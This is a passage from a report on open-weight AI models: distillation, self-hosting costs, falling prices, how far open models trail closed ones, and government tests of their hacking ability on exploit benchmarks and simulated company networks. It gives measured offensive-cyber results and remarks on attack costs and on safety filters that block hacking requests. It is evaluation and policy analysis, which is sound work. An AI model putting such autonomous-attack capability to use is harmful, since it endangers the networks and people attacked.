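| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35 GB | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B, not a reasoning model) | 336 GB | 39.2% | 59.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o (closed, not a reasoning model) | – | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's ability at about a twentieth of its size. The researchers presented the smallest model as surpassing the best closed models, but it did so only in mathematics and scored well below GPT-4o on science and programming.

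Distillation also worked much better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the smaller model. DeepSeek tried the latter on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. In early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on that test, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. At least with the methods of that time, producing a good small reasoning model required first having a good large one.

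Once the large base model exists, the remaining training is cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the much larger cost of the base model. Producing the training examples accounted for only $10,000 of that. The company gave no figure for the distillation itself, but its cost can be roughly estimated. The examples come to 4.3 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so two or three passes over the data with a 32-billion-parameter model require around 2 × 10²¹ operations. A data-centre chip that achieves 400 trillion operations a second would need about 1,400 hours, which costs about $3,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Many small firms and some private individuals could afford that.

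The research organisation Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to have optimised them for particular benchmarks, so the gap to larger models may be wider in real use than in the table. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that distilled models usually had less ability per parameter than the models they came from, though it predates R1. But the table is old. Seven months after R1, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1% on the same mathematics test with fewer parameters than the 32-billion-parameter distilled model.

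### What a million tokens costs

A machine's cost has two parts, the purchase price spread over its working life and the electricity:

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens per hour

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) gives a realistic cost of about 35 cents per hour of use for a $1,999 RTX 5090 in a $700 computer. The hardware accounts for 20.5 cents, assuming it is in use half the time for three years. Electricity at European business rates adds 14.4 cents, with the whole machine drawing 675 watts.

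Suppose one person runs gpt-oss-20b on this machine at 200 tokens a second, a bit over 40% of the theoretical ceiling. That is 720,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about 48 cents per million tokens.

Serving many requests together is far cheaper because the processor can read a weight once and use it for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model gains less from this when there are few requests, since different tokens need different experts. With 32 requests at once, and assuming the router spreads them evenly, the model uses nearly 99% of its experts at every step. The processor then reads about 12.5 GB per step rather than 3.7 GB, but each step yields 32 tokens, so the ceiling rises to roughly 4,600 tokens a second. Knoop and Holtmann measured 3,305 with short questions and answers. At that speed, a million tokens costs about 3 cents, a sixteenth of what the single user pays.

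Both figures assume that the machine is busy twelve hours a day. A private person's machine rarely is, but its purchase price still comes to $2.46 a day over three years, so each token costs more when the machine produces fewer of them. The table compares this machine with two inexpensive closed models at their January 2026 prices. Knoop and Holtmann give these as $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, and $0.25 and $2.00 for GPT-5 mini. The table assumes that users send as many tokens as they receive.

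| Tokens written per day | Own machine, per day | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, one request at a time | $2.48 | $0.05 | $0.23 |
| 1 million, one request at a time | $2.66 | $0.45 | $2.25 |
| 10 million, one request at a time | $4.46 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| 10 million, 32 requests at a time | $2.59 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| 100 million, 32 requests at a time | $3.68 | $45.00 | $225.00 |

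A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, more than most people would want to read in a day. At that daily volume, the owner of the machine pays around fifty times what GPT-5 nano would cost. To break even with nano, a single user would have to keep the model writing for nearly fourteen hours a day, every day for three years. A firm that can batch its requests would need about 5.6 million tokens a day to break even, or about 22,000 short replies, which is plausible for a busy customer-service system. If hosted prices have fallen since January, the break-even volumes are now higher than these.

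How much self-hosting saves depends on which hosted model it is compared with. Knoop and Holtmann think gpt-oss-20b comes close to GPT-5 mini on complex tasks, and compared with GPT-5 mini, self-hosting breaks even for a single user at about 1.2 million tokens a day. Self-hosting looks far cheaper when compared with an expensive frontier model, but a 20-billion-parameter model won't meet the needs of someone who requires a frontier model.

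The same study's headline result, that self-hosting costs 40 to 200 times less than cheap cloud services, counts only electricity. With the price of the card included, an RTX 5090 takes 292 days to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano at 30 million tokens a day, and 8,772 days, or 24 years, at one million a day. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) makes self-hosting look cheaper in another way, by comparing local costs with the price of buying as many tokens as the hardware could produce in working hours, although few offices would use that many.

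The economics are much worse for a single user running a very large model. Even at $2.29 an hour each, the rate that *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* gives for the less capable H100, the sixteen H200 chips that can run K3 would cost about $37 an hour, or nearly $900 a day. To match the $3 and $15 per million tokens that most hosts charged for K3, a renter would need to produce about 565 tokens a second, which requires many users.

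So cheap hosted inference gives an ordinary person little financial reason to run a model at home. Most people who do so have other reasons, such as privacy, working offline, curiosity, or wanting a model that no provider can restrict. Paying $2.48 a day at home instead of five cents for a hosted service will not deter someone with bad intentions. The relevant cost for that person is the $2,700 purchase price, and someone who already owns a gaming computer has paid most of it.

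### How reasoning changes the sums

Reasoning at length can help a model make up for having fewer parameters. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters beats the far larger DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, on all three tests in the table above. It leads by 33 points in mathematics but only three in science, where the questions depend more on knowledge.

OpenAI's models show the same effect, because users can set how long the models reason. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored 37.1% at the low setting and 91.7% at the high one. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which needs nearly five times the memory, scored 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On competition mathematics, a user with a 16 GB machine who is willing to wait can therefore get almost the larger model's accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, however, the smaller model scored only 71.5% at the high setting, while the larger one scored 80.1%.

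Reasoning makes a model's output much longer. DeepSeek's researchers gave R1 and GPT-4o the same 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. R1 therefore used about 14,200 tokens per solved problem, roughly five times GPT-4o's 2,900. But running GPT-4o more often would not have produced the same results. On AIME 2024, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

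gpt-oss-20b generates more than 20,000 tokens to answer an AIME problem at the high setting. Generating 20,000 tokens on the machine in the cost example takes 100 seconds and costs about one cent, compared with two seconds and a fiftieth of a cent for an ordinary 400-token answer. The wait is at least 14 minutes on a desktop without a graphics card. A dense 32-billion-parameter model would take about an hour to generate as much text on that desktop.

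Fifty such problems a day use a million tokens, which brings self-hosting close to break-even with GPT-5 mini. Hosting companies also charge for reasoning tokens, so heavy use of reasoning strengthens the financial case for running one's own machine, provided the owner is willing to wait.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Setting up a model correctly also takes technical skill. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a special chat format, with separate channels for reasoning, tool use and final answers, and says that using it properly is critical to their best performance. For example, the software should delete the model's old reasoning before the next turn of a conversation. A user who gets this wrong may not see an error message and may just conclude that the model is not very good. Ready-made applications now handle such details for popular models, so the skill matters most for new models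 and unusual set-ups.

More hardware does not always help. When Knoop and Holtmann used Qwen3-8B to serve 64 requests at once for several specialised assistants, two RTX 5090s were slower than one because the cards spent so much time exchanging data. Long documents also cause delays. With Gemma3-27B and 32,000-token documents, four users sharing one RTX 5090 waited about 50 seconds for the first word. On a $500 card handling eight requests at once, even an 8-billion-parameter model took nearly ten seconds to start answering about shorter documents.

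The cost table does not include wages. If an employee on $50 an hour spends two hours a month on updates and repairs, that adds about $3.30 a day, more than the daily cost of the machine itself. The table also leaves out a spare card, and a business that depends on one machine has to stop work when that machine fails. The calculation uses list prices, which buyers cannot always get. Osman reported in 2026 that six-year-old RTX 3090s were selling for more than they had cost new.

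The largest omission is long tasks. An agent that works through a hundred steps must keep much of its earlier work in memory, and a single bad step can spoil the result. An agent that never recovers from a mistake finishes 37% of hundred-step tasks if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 13% if each step succeeds 98% of the time. Real agents catch some of their errors, so the actual drop is smaller, but a difference of a point or two per step that is barely noticeable in a chat can still determine whether an agent is usable. Longer reasoning does not reliably help. In a test where the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.6% at medium reasoning and 38.0% at high.

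## Price and benchmark records: how fast performance becomes cheap and open

The hardware calculations describe a single point in time, but a machine that produces a million tokens for 48 cents becomes more useful whenever someone publishes a better model of the same size. Researchers measure this progress either by tracking the price of a fixed level of performance or by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores.

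### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three tests on successive models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the cheapest host's token price at the time. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that tests models and lists what hosting companies charge. For GPQA Diamond, the science test, they had 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and late 2025.

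They then fitted this equation to the data:

log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The aim is to estimate c, the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest.

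On science and competition mathematics, the price of a given score fell by 80% to 90% each year. A result that cost $10 would cost $1 to $2 a year later, and 10 to 40 cents the year after. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the average fall looked similar, but with only 21 prices, the data are also consistent with no fall.

An earlier Epoch AI series had put the fall in price at a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. Epoch tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the growing number of tokens that models use. Its series also began in 2023, when the technology was newer, and included far fewer models.

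The rate of decline varied widely around the average. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. The price of a new ability falls quickly at first and changes little once it is already low.

### Competition, hardware and better models

Prices can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, chips improve, or better-designed models need less computation for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better model design. They looked only at open-weight models, assuming that competition keeps prices close to running costs because any company can host them. They then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs over the same period, and estimated that the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

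This figure is more relevant to self-hosting. Someone who already owns a graphics card benefits when a new model does more with the same computation, but not when cloud companies cut prices to compete. So the cost of self-hosting a given level of performance has probably fallen more slowly than hosted prices have.

The threefold figure is what remains after subtracting other causes, so it includes anything the researchers could not measure separately. For example, hosts with more customers can process more requests together, which makes tokens cheaper. If hosts processed larger batches in 2025 than in 2024, some of the apparent progress in models came from growth in demand, which does not help a person running a model alone.

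### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues, who proposed the densing law in 2024, measured progress by size instead of price. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. At that rate, performance that takes 32 billion parameters today would take 2 billion a year from now. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would shrink from 16 GB to 1 GB, which fits on a phone.

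Individual models can seem to improve even faster. In Epoch AI's table of small models, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scores 62% on GPQA Diamond. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released a little over six months later, scores 61% with about an eighth of the parameters, which amounts to density doubling about every two months. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, Tencent's model scores only 52%, against 74% for DeepSeek's. Epoch collected the scores from several testers, so small differences mean little, but a 22-point gap is large. A model's density depends heavily on which test is used.

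The measure has other weaknesses. The reference models were much smaller than the models under study, so the effective size of a strong model is an extrapolation. Near the top of a test, a gain of one or two points can imply a very large increase in effective size. Density also doesn't account for how many tokens a model generates. A reasoning model that uses ten times as many tokens may get a high density, even though each answer takes more computation. For a mixture-of-experts model, density depends on whether all parameters are counted or only those used for each token. gpt-oss-20b stores nearly six times as many parameters as it uses for any one token.

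The densing law is therefore best read as a statement about memory. It suggests that the hardware needed to reach a given test score has been shrinking fast. It does not imply that the cost of an answer falls sixteenfold a year, or that a phone will soon do everything a workstation does now.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Customers pay for tokens, but they want finished work. The two costs are related like this:

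cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it generates many of them or often fails. R1 used about five times as many tokens per solved mathematics problem as GPT-4o, so it would have been cheaper only if its tokens cost less than a fifth as much.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measured this difference in a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, 23% less than the $4.50 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's (CAISI, 2026). Open models are not always cheaper,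 and the order can change with one release. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

Comparisons limited to solved tasks leave out the money spent on failed ones. Ergo solved 65.4% of Amazon's private software tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026), Ergo cost $1.41 per task, while Opus 5.5 cost about ten times as much and took 3.5 times as long. Dividing these costs by the success rates to account for failures gives about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5.

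That still makes Ergo look better than it is, because someone has to notice and deal with each failure. Ergo saves nearly $13 per task but fails on about 20 more tasks in every hundred. The saving disappears if a failure costs more than about $64 of somebody's time, roughly an hour of a programmer's work. Retrying may not help, since a model often fails the same task every time.

If an automatic check can catch the failures, a company can try every task on the cheap model first and send only the failed ones to Opus 5.5. By Amazon's figures, this would cost about $6.30 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus 5.5 for every task. Automatic checks are common in programming, where tests can show whether code works, but much less common in legal or medical work. Open models are therefore likely to save the most money where mistakes are easy to detect.

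The savings go to buyers who are satisfied with last year's performance, while those who always want the best model have seen no comparable fall in cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average price of running a test on new models stayed level or rose over the period they studied, because the models were larger and wrote longer answers.

### How to turn a score into a lag

A capability lag expresses a difference in scores as a length of time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition:

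lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored as high

By this definition, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's combined index. Both were well behind the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. The lag therefore measures how old the best open model's level of performance is, and can't be used to predict when an open model will match today's best closed one.

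Epoch AI uses its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that took different tests on one scale. These entries from its May 2026 table are enough for a worked example:

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
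| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Closed models therefore passed its level when Gemini 3 Pro was released on 18 November 2025, 153 days before K2.6 came out, which puts the lag at five months. On K2.6's release day, it scored 151.6 and the best closed model scored 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points. The gap grew to 7.8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag in months also grows until a better open model appears, and by 28 May it had passed six months.

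Epoch's main method counts open models as catching up sooner. ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch recalculates them many times on random resamples of the test results. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, it counts as having caught up. Suppose K2.6 passes this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which is only 2.6 points ahead, but not against later leaders. K2.6 would then match the frontier as it stood until 5 February, and its lag on release would be 74 days (about two and a half months), half the strict figure.

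### Estimates for open models of any size

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day of the first five months of 2026 and found an average of four months and eight ECI points, or six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months and seven points. The increase is too small to show a trend, because the earlier estimate has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch calculated it slightly differently, by averaging over levels of ability instead of days.

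The gap has also varied widely around the average. In mid-2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B performed about as well as the best closed model, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models and opened a new gap.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that this cycle is speeding up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era, after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

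The conclusion rests on only three eras and depends on which model opens each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models needed six months to match it. The shorter catch-up times are also compatible with Epoch's steady lag, because closed developers had released several stronger models by the time K2.6 matched Opus 4.5.

### Estimates for models on one graphics card

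None of these averages directly measures what concerns the Chinese regulators, because the leading open models need a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch made a separate estimate for models that fit on a single gaming card. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the best small models and another through the best models of any kind, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

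| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. This may be because voters ask about things that developers of small models have not trained for.

The size limits assume about 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model may write 20,000, which by Epoch's memory figures would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Many good small models are smaller than that, and some use much less memory for text than Epoch assumed, so the longer text probably doesn't change the result much.

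Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's work up to October 2026, includes no update of the estimate of 6 to 12 months, but the May 2026 table allows a rough check. Alibaba's hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters came out in late February 2026 with an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.3 by mid-April 2025. The small model was therefore at least ten months behind by the strict method, though it might count as level with o3 by Epoch's looser one. The hosted service may also differ from the downloadable weights. This is only one model, but its result doesn't suggest that the estimate is badly outdated.

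### Public and private tests

All these figures depend on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the test. At worst, they train the model on the test's own questions. More often, they train it on similar problems, which improves it more on that kind of problem than on others. Closed developers do this too, so it affects the measured lag between open and closed models only if open developers do it more or it raises their scores more.

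Private tests, whose questions are not published, can be used to check results on public ones. A 2026 comparison across seventeen tests found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests. It also found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and had grown since.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a similar pattern. The model was about level with closed models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's nine tests, two of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its selection of tests in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. V4 Pro scored 90% on that public test, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting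 programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, each 200-point increase in ability triples the odds of success, and GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

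Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine tests account for most of this difference. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of one of them, a hacking test, and estimated the rest. They also criticise both CAISI and Epoch for using simple software to run the models as agents, when developers train them to work inside more elaborate tools. Better tools might raise every model's score, so it is unclear whether they would narrow the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

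CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, which is not quite the same as comparing open with closed, and part of its mission is to advance American leadership in AI. Private tests can also be unfair to open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a model on a host other than the developer's own service, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. Such faults may explain some of the difference of several months, but they are unlikely to explain all of it across so many tests.

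Amazon's figures for Ergo, which Computertrends' *AWS představo Ergo, vlastní AI model s otevřenými váhami* (2026) lists, show how much the picture depends on the test:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
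| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

The first two rows show no lag for open models in December 2026. The third shows them far behind, although that test is also public. Developers may have had less time to prepare for this newer kind of test, or open models may be weaker at science. On Amazon's private software tasks, the closed models were again clearly ahead, but Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo beat GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, so if it led on such tasks at the time, Ergo's lag was about seven months at most. This private test could still favour Amazon, which drew the tasks from its own businesses and knows that work better than Moonshot does.

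Other results from 2026 fall in the same range. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber ability. For the largest open models, most of the evidence shows a lag of four to ten months, and the upper half of that range is a better estimate for unfamiliar work. Small models are further behind, and because their developers readily tune them for particular tests, their lag in practical use may be more than a year.

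### Selection and subsidies

The price studies track only the cheapest model at each level of performance, and the lag studies track only the best open model on each date. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the yearly fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of two. They suggest that developers of the other models were prioritizing something else, such as speed. A company that built its software around last year's model will not get the full saving unless it keeps switching models. Some models also lead partly by luck, because test scores are noisy.

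Selection matters less for misuse, because a criminal needs only one suitable model and can try several. The best available model is therefore the right one to follow, but it is hard to know which model is best for a task that no public test covers.

Selection can also make closed models look weaker than they are. Epoch can score only models with results on enough public tests, and the leading closed developers don't release some of their strongest models. Open models are therefore further behind the best closed models that exist than the best ones on sale.

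Prices may be misleading because a seller can charge less than its costs to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices dropped suddenly for closed models with mid-range GPQA Diamond scores but not for open ones, and they suspect competition was the cause. An Amazon executive told Expansión that Ergo's price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens was not a launch promotion. Amazon also wants customers for its cloud service and its own chips, so it could profit from a cheap model through those businesses.

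The hardware calculations suggest that hosting companies can charge low prices for small models without a subsidy. A $2,700 computer that is kept busy can run gpt-oss-20b for about 3 cents per million tokens, so a company that charges several times as much could easily be making a profit. Outsiders know too little about hosts' costs to tell whether the largest models' prices are subsidized.

### What a constant lag implies

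A steady lag behind the closed frontier does not stop open models from becoming more capable. If open models trail by L months, their ability today equals the frontier's ability L months ago, and it rises as fast as the frontier did then. DeepSeek's updated R1 had an ECI of 142.2 in May 2025, and K2.6 had 151.6 eleven months later. The best open models thus gained 9.4 points over that period, more than the eight points by which they trailed the frontier.

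If a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, a lag of four to ten months is only the time others have to prepare. Models that run on a single graphics card would reach that level later, perhaps within a year or so. A longer lag would give people more time, but the lagging models would still reach that level.

Other dangers depend on how attackers' models compare with defenders' models. A bank that screens messages with this year's best closed model may cope well with fraudsters whose models match last year's best, even as both improve. A constant lag could keep the balance between attackers and defenders roughly where it is, provided the defenders buy and install the better model. Small firms and public bodies often take longer than ten months to do that.

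The lag could also stop being constant. Small models may never match larger ones on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Simple extrapolation can mislead, as Epoch's LM Arena data show. Small models gained 125 points a year and the frontier gained 80, with a gap of about 80 points in August 2025. If both trends continued, a gaming computer would run the world's most popular model by mid-2027. That is hard to believe, because whatever improves a small model can usually improve a large one too. Every lag estimate also depends on developers continuing to publish the weights of their best open models, which they could stop doing.

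## Laboratory tests: dangerous abilities and safeguards in open-weight models

An open-weight model that trails closed models by a few months on general tests may trail by more or less in the abilities that worry regulators. Government institutes and non-profit groups therefore test models' hacking and biology abilities directly. They also test whether a model refuses to help with such work, because a more capable model is not necessarily more willing to help.

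### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI chose them because each might have been the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

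Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or working out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

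GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February 2026, at all four levels of difficulty, so it lagged closed models by four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

A real attack takes many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2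 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled.

AISI concludes from these results that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking. On the simulated network, however, V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking even when it was new.

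In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models. Different tests by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, support the lower end. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's hacking ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on servers it controlled, so its result applies to the version anyone can download.

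AISI cautions that it probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tune its software to get the most out of them. It gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan. It also notes that the networks have no defenders and that setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

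### What an attack costs

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
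|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

V4-Pro's $1.19 looks too low next to the $3.48 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged in the spring. This is probably because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so nearly all the tokens in a long run are old text, for which providers charge far less. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

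These savings probably matter less to a criminal than to a company that tests its own defences every night, because even $85 is very little for work that would take an expert 20 hours. The low prices are also for hosted services, whose providers can close an attacker's account.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and found a much wider gap than four to seven months might suggest.

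The evaluators used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for the milestones it reaches. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

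| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The two results are compatible because AISI's study measured the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 could match, while the joint test compared K3 with the newest closed models. Closed models improved greatly in between. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. A model can therefore be only a few months behind the leaders and still score less than half as high.

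CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 helps to show how recent the gap is. In those tests, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57%. K3's 32% is about nine points below GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older, but 44 points below the leaders of July. (The set-ups were not quite the same, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier tests and 24% in the later ones.)

K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten shows that K3 can do it, but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and even at the $85 that a run cost with Opus, ten runs would cost $850. On a real network, though, nine failed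 attempts might well alert somebody.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of the company's test suites. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set but had no verified solutions.

K3 did well on general tests but was weak at advanced attacks. The Decoder suggests the cause may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An adviser to the US government has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. The test results are equally consistent with Moonshot having put less effort into this skill.

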